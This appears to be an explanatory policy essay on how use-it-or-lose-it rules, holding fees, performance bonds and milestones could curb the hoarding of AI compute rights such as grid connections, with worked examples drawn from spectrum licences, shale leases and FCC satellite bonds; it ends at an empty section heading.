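# Use-it-or-lose-it rules and bonds against the hoarding of AI compute rights

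## What are AI compute rights, and when is holding them unused hoarding?

A use-it-or-lose-it rule ends or shrinks a right if the holder does not use it to a required extent by a deadline. Governments attach such rules, along with yearly fees and money pledged in advance, to scarce rights such as those to radio frequencies, mining claims, and river water. They do this to prevent hoarding, which regulators call "warehousing", where someone obtains a right and leaves it unused while others go without. AI computing now depends on scarce rights too, and some of the same conditions have begun to appear in the contracts and rules that govern them.

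### Chips, power and permission

"Compute" is the field's shorthand for computing power. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, distinguishes two senses of the word, the hardware and the amount of calculation a task takes. Engineers count the amount of calculation in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the article likens it to the distance a car travels, as opposed to its speed.

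An AI model needs compute at two stages. In training, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model to set its internal numbers, usually on one supercomputer over a limited period. In inference, the finished model responds to users. A single response takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular model produces so many responses that inference can take far more in total.

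Either activity, at scale, takes a lot of electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a supercomputer with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which draws more than 25 megawatts, not including cooling. The building for such a machine can cost several billion dollars, and its owner must go through a complicated process to get permits and a power allocation before switching it on. So a firm that wants to do AI on a large scale needs chips, power and permits, and it can buy the chips much faster than it can get the other two.

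The same physical bulk makes compute governable. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is detectable, because tens of thousands of chips in a hall the size of several football fields are hard to hide. It is excludable, because whoever controls a chip can keep others off it, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. It is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and measure what each can do. They add a fourth property, that very few companies make the chips, but this matters more for export controls than for hoarding. A use-it-or-lose-it rule relies on the first three, because the authority has to see whether the compute is being used, measure how much, and be able to take the right away.

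Detection is limited, though, and more so for some rights than for others. Sastry and colleagues point out that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it. The owner has to report that, and has to separate AI work from the other work that most data centres also do. An electricity meter can show whether a firm uses its grid connection, but not whether it has carried out a particular training run.

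### Owning chips and holding a right

Here, a compute right is a permission, allocation or reservation that a firm needs in order to build or run AI computing. Chips are property, and a firm can own many of them without the rights it needs to run them. Amazon was in this position in the autumn of 2026. According to internal documents that Business Insider obtained and 龙 relayed in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, the company expected about $5 billion worth of Nvidia racks in August and roughly $3 billion worth in each month after that, and was storing racks in intermediate warehouses because the data centres they were meant for had floor space but not enough power. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) concluded in its headline that chips are easy to buy but power is not. A developer can also hold a right without any chips, such as a signed connection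 agreement for an empty field.

Three compute rights matter here, and they differ a good deal in how real they are.

A grid connection is the legal permission to draw a stated amount of power at a stated place. Applicants wait for it in an interconnection queue, the list of projects seeking to connect. The US rules are unsettled. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform the way they connect data centres and other large users. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders did not themselves change any tariff, the operator's binding book of rates and rules. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that the operators filed their proposals on November 16. One of them,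 PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, wants to study new power plants and new large users together in one one-year review.

Allocations of shared computing time also exist today. A public or university computing centre grants a research group a set number of hours on its machines over a fixed period, and hours that one group holds but doesn't use are unavailable to other groups. Governments already subsidise such access for users outside the big technology companies. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues name academics and start-ups among the natural recipients.

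Training-run quotas, by contrast, are mainly a proposal. A quota would let its holder use up to a stated amount of computation to train AI models. Existing law is milder. The European Union's AI Act contains a compute threshold, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked, but a developer that crosses such a threshold takes on duties rather than using up an allowance. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats the thresholds as triggers for reporting and closer scrutiny.

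A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that firms would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release. In November Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described the result as a permitting process in all but name. Congress had not passed the bill. Even if it did, a permit to work on advanced AI would not be a quota, because it need not limit the total computation that permit holders use. Proposals that do ration quantities tend to ration something other than training compute. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would cap inference and deliberately exempt training, while *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a scheme that would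 sell tradable permits to build compute.

### Four holders of an idle right

Hoarding means holding a scarce right without using it, in order to resell it, keep the option of using it later, or keep rivals out. This definition is harder to apply than it sounds. Suppose four firms each have a 200-megawatt connection in the same region, and eighteen months after signing, none of them draws any power.

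The first firm has bought the land and ordered its transformers, but the transformers are late. Such delays are common in 2026. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) lists equipment shortages, labour shortages and permit delays among the things holding up data-centre projects. The firm would use its right immediately if it could, so it is not hoarding.

The definition is a little harder to apply to the second firm, which already runs a data centre next door and is keeping the connection in reserve. If the reserve is for something definite, such as a second building with a construction date or cover for a failure at another site, then it is prudent, like a hospital's store of diesel for its backup generator. But if the firm just wants to be able to build if the market turns out well, it is holding the right for its option value, meaning the value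 of being able to use it later without having to use it now. That does count as hoarding, since the firm keeps its flexibility while the next applicant in the queue has to wait. There is no sharp line between the two cases.

The third firm never meant to build and plans to sell the site, including its connection, to a technology company. It may still be useful, since putting together land, permits and power is real work and a specialist may do it better than the eventual user. If the firm sells promptly, it does little harm. It becomes a hoarder when it leaves the connection idle and waits for the price to rise.

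The fourth firm has all the power it needs elsewhere and took this connection to keep it from a competitor. It gains foreclosure value, the benefit a firm gets when a rival goes without. It is the clearest hoarder of the four and probably the hardest to dislodge, because it does not want to sell to the buyer who wants the right most.

The meter reads zero at all four sites. Asking the firms about their motives would not help an official much, because each can say that its transformers are late, and in 2026 this would be true of some of the hoarders. A firm can also have several motives at once. There are at least three explanations for Amazon's warehoused racks, all of which 龙 reports. The company's spokesperson said it was best practice to stage hardware near a site until the power is ready. Analysts at Bernstein pointed out that power permits, cooling, construction and hardware each move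 at their own pace. Other commentators thought Amazon was taking ownership early to keep the chips from competitors. All three could be true, and Amazon's own managers might struggle to say how much each mattered. Although chips are not rights, an official would have the same trouble working out why a firm has left a grid connection idle.

An authority therefore has to act on things it can observe, such as a project's progress and the applicant's behavior at the start. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Energy Department told FERC it would be helpful to track continuously whether a project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled". The department was concerned with charging the right customers for new power plants, but the same record would also reveal unused connections. Akin Gump's *FERC Directs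 PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* quotes FERC on the need to deter "speculative or duplicative requests". Officials can count duplicate requests, although they cannot observe speculation directly.

PJM's temporary fast track for new power plants screens applicants without examining their motives. According to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026), an applicant must control its whole site and put down a $500,000 study deposit plus a readiness deposit of $15,000 per megawatt. For the smallest eligible project, 250 megawatts, the readiness deposit is $3.75 million. These terms apply to generators, but the same kinds of terms would work for data centres.

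Observable tests can produce errors in both directions. The first firm would miss a strict deadline even though it did nothing wrong. The fourth firm can meet the same deadline through token use, which is activity carried out only to satisfy the requirement. For example, it can put up a small hall, fill it with old servers and leave them running. The authority can spare the first firm with a waiver, a decision not to apply the condition to a particular holder, but the fourth firm will then ask for one too and cite transformers as the reason for its delay.

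### The tools

A use requirement sets how much use is enough and by what date, such as a number of megawatts drawn or a share of the granted computing hours used. It directly addresses what the authority cares about, but on its own it gives no warning of trouble before the date arrives.

A milestone is a dated stage of construction or deployment that the holder must reach to keep the right. A data centre might have one for securing the land, a second for laying foundations and a third for drawing power. With milestones, the authority can catch a stalled project in its first year instead of its fifth.

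A holding fee is a recurring charge for keeping a right, whether or not the holder uses it. The official who collects it does not have to judge the holder's progress. A firm with no real plans to use the right has a reason to give it back each time the fee is due, although a rich firm may pay to keep it.

A performance bond is money that the holder puts up, or that a guarantor promises to pay, which the authority collects if the holder fails to do what it promised. The guarantor, called a surety, is a company that charges a fee and can reclaim from the holder whatever it pays out.

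Forfeiture means that the holder loses the right, or the money pledged with it, for failing to meet a condition. If the holder loses the right, someone else can have it, but a holder that loses only the money keeps the right and may come to see the payment as the price of more delay.

These tools are often used together. 龙 reports that Amazon's cloud division keeps an internal dashboard called "Secured Power at Risk", which tracks, among other things, use-it-or-lose-it clauses under which the company can forfeit power it has already secured if a project misses its milestones. Amazon has 13.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in operation and another 44 gigawatts in development.

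### One bond, from posting to release

Bonds are the least familiar of these tools, so it is worth following one through. Suppose an authority grants a developer a 200-megawatt connection on condition that the site draws at least 100 megawatts by the end of 2029, and asks for a $10 million bond. (The figures are invented. How large a bond must be before it changes anyone's behaviour is a calculation of its own.)

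The developer could hand over $10 million in cash and get it back later, but it will more likely go to a surety for a bond. The North Carolina Department of Insurance's *Surety Bonds* lists three parties to a bond: the principal, who owes the performance (here, the developer); the obligee, whom the bond protects (the authority); and the surety, usually an insurance company. The surety first studies the developer's finances and business history and sets its price accordingly, which Surety Bonds Direct, a seller of bonds, calls underwriting. It will also often have the developer sign an indemnity agreement, which, according to the insurer Nationwide, obliges the principal to repay the surety for any loss. The surety then issues the bond, the developer lodges it with the authority, and the developer gets the connection.

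If the site draws its 100 megawatts in time, the authority releases the bond. The developer has lost only the surety's fees.

If the site is still not operating in January 2030, the authority declares a default and makes a claim. The surety checks that the claim is valid, pays up to the $10 million stated in the bond, and then seeks repayment from the developer. This repayment is the main difference between a bond and insurance, since an insured driver who crashes does not expect to reimburse the insurer. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the surety bears the loss. That risk gives the surety a reason to turn away applicants who look unlikely to build, so it does some of the authority's screening.

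On a construction contract, the surety may take over and have someone finish the job instead of paying out, as the North Carolina Department of Insurance explains. That remedy suits a school or a bridge better than a compute right, because a surety has no use for 100 megawatts of AI computing. A bond against hoarding would therefore normally just pay out.

The bond's wording determines whether a site that reached 60 megawatts forfeits the whole sum or two-fifths of it, and whether late transformers excuse any of the shortfall. *Bond Provisions and General Indemnity Agreement*, a chapter from the American Bar Association, quotes the remark that an obligee's own bond form is often a product of its "most recent bad experience". For example, if the last surety was slow, the next form allows less time. Authorities that have never bonded a data centre don't yet have such experience to draw on when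 they write their forms.

The bonds discussed so far secure use, but many bonds on mines and oil wells secure clean-up instead. The two are easy to confuse because their paperwork is so similar. The regulator bases the amount of a clean-up bond on the cost of restoring the land, spends the money on restoration if the operator walks away, and releases the bond once the land is restored. Such a bond does nothing to prevent hoarding. A company that never digs leaves nothing to restore, so the regulator never has grounds to collect, and if the bond only falls due when digging starts, holding the claim unused is cheaper than working it. Similarly, a data-centre developer whose bond secured a promise to dismantle an abandoned site could leave the land empty for ten years and get the full bond back.

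## When does a deadline, a fee or a bond change what a holder does?

A bond that the holder forfeits by leaving a right idle changes the holder's behaviour only if the bond is large enough. Between 1982 and 1993, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave away radio spectrum licences in lotteries that nearly anyone could enter. *Depreciating Licenses* (Weyl and Zhang, 2021) recounts that many winners had no intention of building a network and held their licences for years before selling them. Evidently, holding an idle licence cost them less than they expected to sell it for.

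### The filing calculation

Let q be the chance that an applicant builds and P its profit if it does. Let F be the value of holding the right unused, whether from reselling it or from keeping a rival out, and B the bond that the applicant loses if it builds nothing. Filing is worthwhile when

qP + F > (1 − q)B

The bond deters the applicant only if the expected loss of the bond, (1 − q)B, exceeds the expected profit from building, qP, plus the value of the idle right, F. B therefore has to exceed (qP + F) / (1 − q).

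A speculator with a 5% chance of building a data centre that would earn $500 million has an expected profit of $25 million. If an idle right is worth nothing to it, the bond must exceed $25 million divided by 0.95, or about $26 million, to deter it from filing. With a $10 million bond, it would still expect to gain $15.5 million, so it would file.

If a competent developer wants one data centre but files in twenty places to see which connection comes through first, each filing has only a 5% chance of leading to a building. With a $26 million bond on each filing, the developer would forfeit nineteen bonds, about $500 million in all, which would wipe out its profit. A bond can therefore deter the duplicate requests that worry FERC.

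Now suppose F, the value of the idle right, is $200 million. The bond has to exceed $225 million divided by 0.95, or about $237 million, nine times as much for the same project and chance of completion. This figure counts F in full, as if the holder gained it whether or not it built, which fits a holder who wants to exclude a rival. If the holder collects F only when it builds nothing, the figure is about $226 million. An authority that sets its bond by studying construction plans could get the amount badly wrong, because the plans contain no information about F and the applicant has no reason to volunteer it.

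A serious entrant would still file at the higher bond of $237 million. With a 50% chance of building and no interest in an idle right, it has an expected profit of $250 million and an expected loss of about $118 million. It would file at any bond up to $500 million. So in theory, the $237 million bond deters the other applicant but not the serious one.

The higher bond is hard for the entrant to post, though not for a large incumbent. A surety can recover its money only from what the entrant owns, and here it faces an even chance of a claim, so it will probably want collateral, perhaps for the whole amount. The entrant needs that cash for transformers and concrete. If the authority has underestimated the incumbent's F, the higher bond can drive out the entrant while the incumbent keeps hoarding.

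### Holders with few assets

The inequality also assumes that a holder who owes B will pay B. Suppose the authority takes no security and announces a $26 million penalty for failing to build. A company set up for this one project, with $2 million in the bank, can lose only the $2 million. It compares an expected profit of $25 million with an expected loss of $1.9 million and files, as it would if the penalty were $237 million.

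Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that a large gamble may be worth taking if a firm's potential costs exceed its assets and it can shed those costs in bankruptcy. A rich company can also limit its losses this way by putting each project into its own subsidiary. Unless the parent signs a guarantee, the authority is in the same position as it was with the $2 million company.

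Requiring the security in advance deals with the collection problem, and some evidence suggests that it changes who takes part. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas insurance requirement that made it harder for oil and gas firms to escape liability through bankruptcy. Small firms produced less, and their environmental outcomes improved substantially. Most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

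That shift was mostly a benefit in Texas, but it is less clear that it would be for compute rights, since larger firms may gain the most from keeping rivals out. One partial remedy is to require things that a serious applicant would pay for anyway, such as control of the site, which PJM requires in its fast track for power plants. This costs a real developer little extra because it needs the land, but someone filing in twenty places would need control of twenty sites.

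### What an idle right is worth

Part of a right's value comes from being able to wait before using it. Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion to build, and in two years it will be worth either $1.5 billion or $0.7 billion, with equal chances. Building today earns $100 million on average. A firm that waits, and builds only if the value is high, has a 50% chance of earning $500 million, which averages $250 million. Waiting therefore earns $150 million more, ignoring interest and the revenue the firm gives up in the meantime. The serious entrant from the filing example is in this position, with a real project and a strong reason to delay it.

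With the same numbers, the bond should be no more than $300 million, which is what the firm loses by building in the bad case. If the bond is $237 million, the firm would rather forfeit it and walk away, which frees the connection for someone else. If the bond is $350 million, the firm builds, because it loses less by building than by forfeiting. The authority would record a project completed on time, but the country would have spent $1 billion on something worth $700 million.

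Foreclosure value is harder to justify than option value. In a filing to the FCC, the Department of Justice (2013) contrasted it with "use value", the revenue a carrier gets from operating the spectrum. The highest bidder for a right is normally the firm that can do most with it, but a dominant carrier will also pay to protect the margins it earns from existing customers. That part of its bid is the foreclosure value, and it reflects no benefit to consumers. The Department thought a carrier might even buy spectrum and leave it unused.

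Marx (2013), a former chief economist of the FCC, disagreed. She argued that theory and evidence contradicted the supposed risk of foreclosure in the FCC's coming auction, and that restrictions on bidders would reduce revenue. Verizon, which hosts her submission on its website, was the largest US carrier and had an interest in bidding freely, though that doesn't make her wrong. The Department's case was strongest where a few firms had large margins to protect. The Department also suggested a useful test, which is to expect rivals to make the best use of new spectrum unless there is compelling evidence that the leading firms already use their existing licences efficiently and still lack capacity. A grid operator could apply the same test to a data-centre company's existing connections.

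In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery worked out when an incumbent would buy a right to keep an entrant out, using the case of a patent on a new product. *Innovation and the persistence of monopoly under diseconomies of scope or scale* (Delbono and Lambertini, 2022) sets out their case as an auction. The entrant will bid up to the profit it would make as a competitor, and the incumbent will bid up to the profit it would lose if the entrant won. Since competition lowers prices, two rivals usually earn less in total than one monopolist, so the incumbent would lose more than the entrant would gain.

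In their basic model, with identical products and no production costs, a monopolist earning $1 billion would earn $444 million after entry, and so would the entrant. The entrant would therefore bid up to $444 million for the patent, while the incumbent would bid up to $556 million, the profit it would lose to entry. The incumbent can therefore win the patent and leave it unused. It outbids the entrant for a patent it will shelve only if the products are close substitutes, above about 0.83 on the model's scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). By the same logic, a chatbot company would gain more from keeping a grid connection away from another chatbot company than from a weather-forecasting centre.

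The size of the bond needed also depends on how the authority allocates the right. Under Gilbert and Newbery's condition, as summarised by Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017), a monopolist shelves the patent if pre-emption costs less than the profits it gains by preventing entry. In an auction, the incumbent has already paid $444 million to win, so forfeiting a bond of a little over $111 million would wipe out its remaining gain. If it got the right free by being first in a queue, the bond would have to exceed $556 million. Queues for grid connections are closer to the second situation.

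Pre-emption does not always succeed. Delbono and Lambertini show that the entrant can win if the incumbent finds it costly to make both products together. They also cite Jennifer Reinganum's 1983 model of an uncertain race for a drastic innovation, meaning one good enough to drive the loser out of the market. In that model, the entrant has the stronger incentive. A firm that wants to block a rival's data centre may also have to buy every good site in reach, whereas a single patent was enough in Gilbert and Newbery's model.

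Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that their result depends on the patent not being transferable afterwards. If it can be transferred, an entrant who is better at developing the technology always wins the race, and pre-emptive patenting never happens. The incumbent or the entrant then buys the other's patent, so consumers still face a monopoly. Banning the resale of compute rights would therefore remove the speculator's profit but also preserve the condition that makes pre-emption attractive.

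### Bonds that rise, bonds that shrink and yearly fees

Two bonds of the same size can work quite differently depending on when the money is at risk. Compare three schemes that each cost a holder at most $25 million over five years. In the first, the holder posts the full $25 million at the start and gets it back in proportion to the capacity it deploys. In the second, the bond grows by $5 million a year, and a holder that gives up forfeits the amount accumulated so far. (The FCC's satellite bonds grow over time in roughly this way.) In the third, the holder pays a fee of $5 million a year, similar to the much smaller annual fee on US mining claims. Assume that every applicant finds out after one year whether it will build, and that those that do build finish at the end of the fifth year.

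| | Bond that shrinks with deployment | Bond that rises with time | Yearly fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at filing, speculator (q = 5%) | $23.75m | $4.75m | $6m |
| Expected cost at filing, serious entrant (q = 50%) | $12.5m | $2.5m | $15m |
| Extra cost of keeping a dead project from year one to year five | none | $20m | $20m |

The bond that shrinks with deployment is by far the best at deterring the speculator. After the first year, however, a holder whose project has failed loses $25 million whether it gives up the right now or at the deadline, so it may as well keep the right and hope that the market recovers. The rising bond and the yearly fee both get the right back four years earlier, because keeping it costs the holder another $5 million each year.

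These aims conflict. An authority could refund $20 million to anyone who surrenders the right in the first year, and holders with dead projects would then return their rights sooner. But a speculator would know about the refund when it filed, so filing would be as cheap as under the rising bond. A reasonable compromise is a bond with a fixed part, which the holder forfeits on any failure, and a part that grows with time, though serious entrants would need more credit to post it.

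At the filing stage, a serious entrant can expect to pay $15 million in fees and a speculator only $6 million, because the entrant is more likely to stay for the full five years. The authority can correct this by ending the fee once the site is in use, which also gives the holder a reason to finish sooner. However, the authority then needs a test of use, which a plain fee doesn't require.

Neither bond does much to speed up building by itself. If a surety charges 2% a year, finishing a year early saves the holder $500,000 on the full bond, which is trivial next to a $1 billion data centre. A gradual release at least avoids encouraging token construction, because on a 200-megawatt site each megawatt releases $125,000 of bond but costs about $5 million to build. The authority needs a deadline to make a firm build earlier than it wants to.

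### What deadlines do to timing

A deadline limits how long the holder can profit from an idle right. If excluding a rival is worth $40 million a year, the $200 million used earlier represents five years of exclusion. A two-year deadline reduces F to $80 million, so a bond of about $111 million is enough to deter the speculator, compared with $237 million without the deadline. But firms also adjust their construction plans to suit the deadline, as shale gas drillers have done.

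In the US, a landowner typically leases mineral rights to a drilling firm for an upfront payment and a royalty, which is a share of the revenue. The lease ends at a set deadline unless the firm has a producing well by then, in which case the firm keeps the lease for as long as production continues. *Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development* (Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis, 2024) studies the Haynesville Shale in Louisiana, where the state groups leases into units of about a square mile and one producing well keeps all the current leases in a unit in force. The data cover 38,694 leases in 1,226 units. About 92% of the leases gave the firm three years, and 78% let it pay for an extension, usually of two more years.

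They compared the date of the first well in each unit with the date on which the first lease there would expire. Drilling bunched heavily in the months just before expiry. Where the lease had an extension clause, the bunching was weaker at the original date and a larger spike came before the extended one. The second spike is hard to explain by anything except the deadline. Gas prices don't explain the timing well, since they peaked in early 2008, about two years before drilling did.

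Firms drilled in 712 of the units, and in 74% of those they drilled only one well. These were real wells, which the firms completed, and their output and reported costs were not unusually low. But they were poor investments. In a sample of 73 drilled units, Herrnstadt and colleagues estimated that a first well earned $1.18 million on average when no acreage was about to expire. When more than a tenth of the acreage was about to expire, it earned $0.24 million on average, and 37% of such wells lost money. A well cost about $10 million, and drilling it gave the firm the right to drill more wells in the same unit whenever it liked. A rule that let a firm hold a 200-megawatt connection indefinitely by building one hall of servers would invite the same behaviour.

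Bunching alone does not prove that the deadlines did harm, because the firms might otherwise have waited too long. A royalty gives them a reason to delay, because the firm pays the whole cost of a well but gets only part of the revenue. Herrnstadt and colleagues modeled the firms' decisions for an average unit with and without a 25% royalty and a five-year deadline. Total surplus here means the combined after-tax gain to the firm and the landowner.

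| Lease terms | Chance of a well within five years | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| No royalty, no deadline | 29.7% | $2.60m |
| Deadline only | 90.4% | $2.14m |
| Royalty only | 7.9% | $1.71m |
| Royalty and deadline | 25.3% | $1.76m |

The deadline tripled drilling and made things worse when there was no royalty. It helped a little when combined with a royalty, bringing drilling back near the best rate and recovering, on average over all units, 7.3% of the surplus that the royalty had destroyed. So a deadline is useful when the holder has a reason to wait longer than would be best for everyone. A firm in a grid queue has such a reason, since it bears none of the harm its delay does to the applicants behind it, and a firm with foreclosure value has a stronger one. If a firm is waiting only because demand is uncertain and nobody else wants the connection, a deadline makes it build at the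 wrong time.

Two further results bear on how to write the rule. First, the deadline affected only the first well in a unit. When Herrnstadt and colleagues reran the model with room for only one well per unit, so that the deadline covered all possible drilling, the deadline recovered 21% of the loss. This supports milestones that cover the whole of a granted capacity. Second, the $1.76 million in the table includes the value of drilling the unit later under a new lease. Without that value, the figure is $0.76 million. An authority that took three years to reassign a forfeited grid connection would therefore lose much of the benefit of taking it back.

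### Fees on a price the holder names

With a bond or a deadline, someone must decide what counts as use, and with a flat fee, someone must set the amount. Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang (2017), in *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses*, proposed a "depreciating licence" that requires neither decision. The holder declares a price for its licence and pays 10–20% of that price each year. It can keep the licence indefinitely, but must sell to anyone who offers the declared price. Weyl and Zhang (2016), in *Ownership of the Means of Production*, credit the idea to the economist Arnold Harberger, who suggested it in 1965 for property taxes.

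Suppose a firm must declare a price for its grid connection, pay 10% of that price each year, and sell to anyone who offers it. If the firm values the connection at $100 million and declares that price, it pays $10 million a year. It could declare $20 million and pay $2 million, but then a competitor could take the connection for $20 million. A speculator holding out for $300 million has to declare $300 million and pay $30 million a year while waiting. No official has to visit the site or hear explanations about late transformers, and a small firm doesn't have to post a large bond before it starts.

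The later version, in Weyl and Zhang's 2021 paper, uses auctions to set the price. At each auction the government in effect owns a fraction of the licence, say 10%, and the holder owns the rest. If the holder bids highest, it pays the government 10% of the next-highest bid and keeps the licence. If a newcomer wins, it pays the next-highest bid, of which 90% goes to the old holder. Milgrom and colleagues suggested something similar, a "foothold auction" every three years, as a smaller change to the FCC's existing practice. In an earlier draft of *Depreciating Licenses* (2018), Weyl and Zhang proposed choosing the rate by watching how often licences change hands.

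These schemes make idleness costly, but they still give the right to whoever will pay most for it. In the pre-emption example, the incumbent gained $556 million from excluding a rival that would have earned $444 million. The incumbent can name a price that the rival won't pay and keep the right idle. Raising the fee rate would not dislodge it, because the rival would also have to pay the fee and would offer less for the licence. Weyl and Zhang assume in their model that outsiders are unaffected by who holds the licence. Where they are affected, the paper suggests that the government subsidise some bidders and tax others, which requires the kind of judgement about firms that the Department of Justice asked the FCC to make.

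The main objection to a fee is that holders will invest less. If a firm improves what it holds, the price rises and so does the fee. In Weyl and Zhang's model, the holder keeps only a fraction 1 − τ of the value it adds, where τ is the fee rate. At 10%, it will pass up any improvement that returns less than about $1.11 per dollar spent. The holder's share is smaller for investments that take longer to pay off, falling to (1 − τ) raised to the power χ + 1 for one that pays off χ periods later. With yearly auctions at 10%, that is 53% after five years and 31% after ten.

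Weyl and Zhang reply that a small fee does little damage. A holder who pays no fee invests until the last dollar just earns itself back, so society loses almost nothing if that dollar is not invested. The same holder asks too much for its licence and turns away buyers who could do substantially more with it, so a slightly lower price brings a real gain. The best rate is therefore always above zero, and a similar argument shows that it is below 100%. In their numerical illustration, the best rate is about 34% and raises total welfare by about 2%. Milgrom and colleagues add that the licence never expires, unlike the three-year licences that the FCC was then considering, and that a holder that has invested heavily in its network can declare a higher price and collect it if someone buys.

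For spectrum this is a fairly good answer. It is weaker for a data centre, which loses most of its value if someone else buys its grid connection. Suppose the connection is worth $50 million and the finished building $1 billion. A firm that has built nothing declares $50 million and pays $5 million a year, while a firm that has built must declare $1.05 billion to be safe and pays $105 million. The firm that used its right would pay the most. Weyl and Zhang mention that the rate could start very low and rise later, to protect heavy early investment, but the early years are also when a hoarder leaves its site empty. The authority could instead exempt a site from the fee once the data centre is running. That would bring back the test of use, because an official would have to decide what counts as running.

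## How do satellite licences use milestones and bonds against warehousing?

For about ten years, the FCC made satellite operators post a bond that grew the longer they held a licence without building. In July 2026 it switched to a bond that shrinks as operators launch satellites, and it softened its penalty for missing a construction deadline. Seven weeks earlier, it had excused Amazon from the old penalty.

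### Paper satellites

Two satellites that use the same frequencies can interfere with each other if they are close together in the sky. To prevent this, the FCC normally keeps geostationary satellites, which stay above a fixed point on the equator, two degrees apart. The stretch of orbit from which they can serve the mainland United States is 88 degrees wide, as defined in the FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), so it has room for about 45 of them on any one set of frequencies. Satellites in lower orbits move across the sky, and thousands of them can share a band. But when satellites from two networks line up over the same dish, one operator has to give way.

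When two satellite operators' signals interfere, which operator gives way depends largely on when they applied. The FCC handles applications for low-orbit broadband networks in batches called processing rounds. Operators in the same round have to coordinate with each other, while those in later rounds have to protect earlier ones from interference for ten years. A place in an early round is therefore valuable, and under the old system applicants had to act fast, because they had about 30 days to join a round after the first application in a band.

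In *When the Assembly Line Breaks Down*, Dunstan, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues that any company contemplating a constellation had every reason to file. A round that the operator OneWeb started in 2016 drew eleven competing applications, and by 2021 four rounds had drawn 43 applications. When a band can't fit all the qualified applicants, the FCC divides it equally among them, without knowing which ones will build. An applicant that has only drawings can therefore reduce the spectrum available to one that already has a factory.

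The industry calls such projects "paper satellites". Dunstan traces the problem to 1990, when Tonga applied for 16 geostationary positions at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that registers frequencies and orbits worldwide. Tonga had no realistic plan to launch anything, but it got six of the positions the next year. In the United States, Teledesic proposed 840 satellites, cut the number to 288, and handed back its licence in 2003 after launching one test satellite. Applicants now ask for far more satellites, and SpaceX has asked for up to a million for its proposed orbital data centre.

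The ITU now sets milestones for large constellations. An operator has seven years to bring its filing into use, which takes only one working satellite. It must then have 10% of the constellation in orbit after nine years, half after twelve and all of it after fourteen. If it misses the nine-year milestone, the ITU cuts its filing to ten times the number of satellites it has in orbit. For later misses, the limit is twice the number in orbit at twelve years and only the number in orbit at fourteen. For example, an operator that filed for 1,000 satellites and has 60 in orbit after nine years keeps the right to 600. If it has 200 in orbit after twelve years, it keeps the right to 400 and has two years to launch the other 200.

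This schedule lets operators build slowly, which burdens other operators. In comments to the FCC, TechFreedom (2026) imagined two companies with licences for 100 satellites each, one from the 2026 round and the other from the 2027 round. The 2027 company has 50 satellites up by 2032 and all 100 by 2035. The 2026 company launches its first in 2033 and has ten by 2035, which is all that the ITU requires. The 2027 company must still protect those ten satellites and plan around the 90 that do not exist. The ten provide almost no service, because low-orbit satellites keep moving and a network needs many of them before a customer always has one overhead. A phone company that has built a tenth of its masts, by contrast, can fully serve a tenth of its territory.

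### Half in six years, and a bond that rises

The FCC has been stricter than the ITU. Until 2017 it gave operators six years to launch their whole constellation. After that it required half the constellation within six years of getting the licence and all of it within nine. If an operator missed the halfway milestone, it lost its bond and the FCC cut its licence to the number of satellites it had in orbit that day, so an operator with 60 of its 1,000 licensed satellites in orbit would have kept a licence for 60.

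The FCC wanted this cap to discourage oversized constellations, but the cap is a weak deterrent by itself. If a company wants 300 satellites, asks for 3,000 and launches 300, it loses only the 2,700 it never wanted, so the bond is the only part of the penalty that hurts it. Meanwhile, everyone in later rounds has had to plan around 3,000 satellites for six years.

The FCC first required bonds from satellite licensees in 2003, and in 2015 it made them rise with time. For a low-orbit system, the amount at stake was

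bond = $1,000,000 + $4,000,000 × D / 2192

where D is the number of days since the grant. D stops counting at 2,192 days, which is six years. The bond therefore started at $1 million and grew by about $667,000 a year to a maximum of $5 million. (For geostationary satellites, which had a single five-year milestone, it rose from $1 million to $3 million.) An operator that reached the halfway milestone got its bond released. One that surrendered the licence before then forfeited whatever the formula gave on that day, so the FCC expected operators whose plans had changed to surrender early.

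The bond gave companies only a weak incentive to surrender unused licences early. A company that gave up after one year owed $1.67 million, and one that held on for all six years owed $5 million, so the five extra years cost about $3.3 million plus the surety's fees. A one-in-ten chance of selling the licence for $40 million has an expected value of $4 million, which would more than cover that cost.

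The FCC's definition of warehousing is wider than ordinary hoarding. It covers a company that never intended to build, one that is not fully committed, and one that "finds out after accepting the license that it is unable to fulfill" its obligations. A developer waiting for late equipment could therefore count as warehousing even if it is otherwise ready to start. The FCC does not have to prove a motive, but it does have to decide when to excuse a failure to build. It made two such decisions in 2025 and 2026, with different outcomes.

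### The bond that ended a licence

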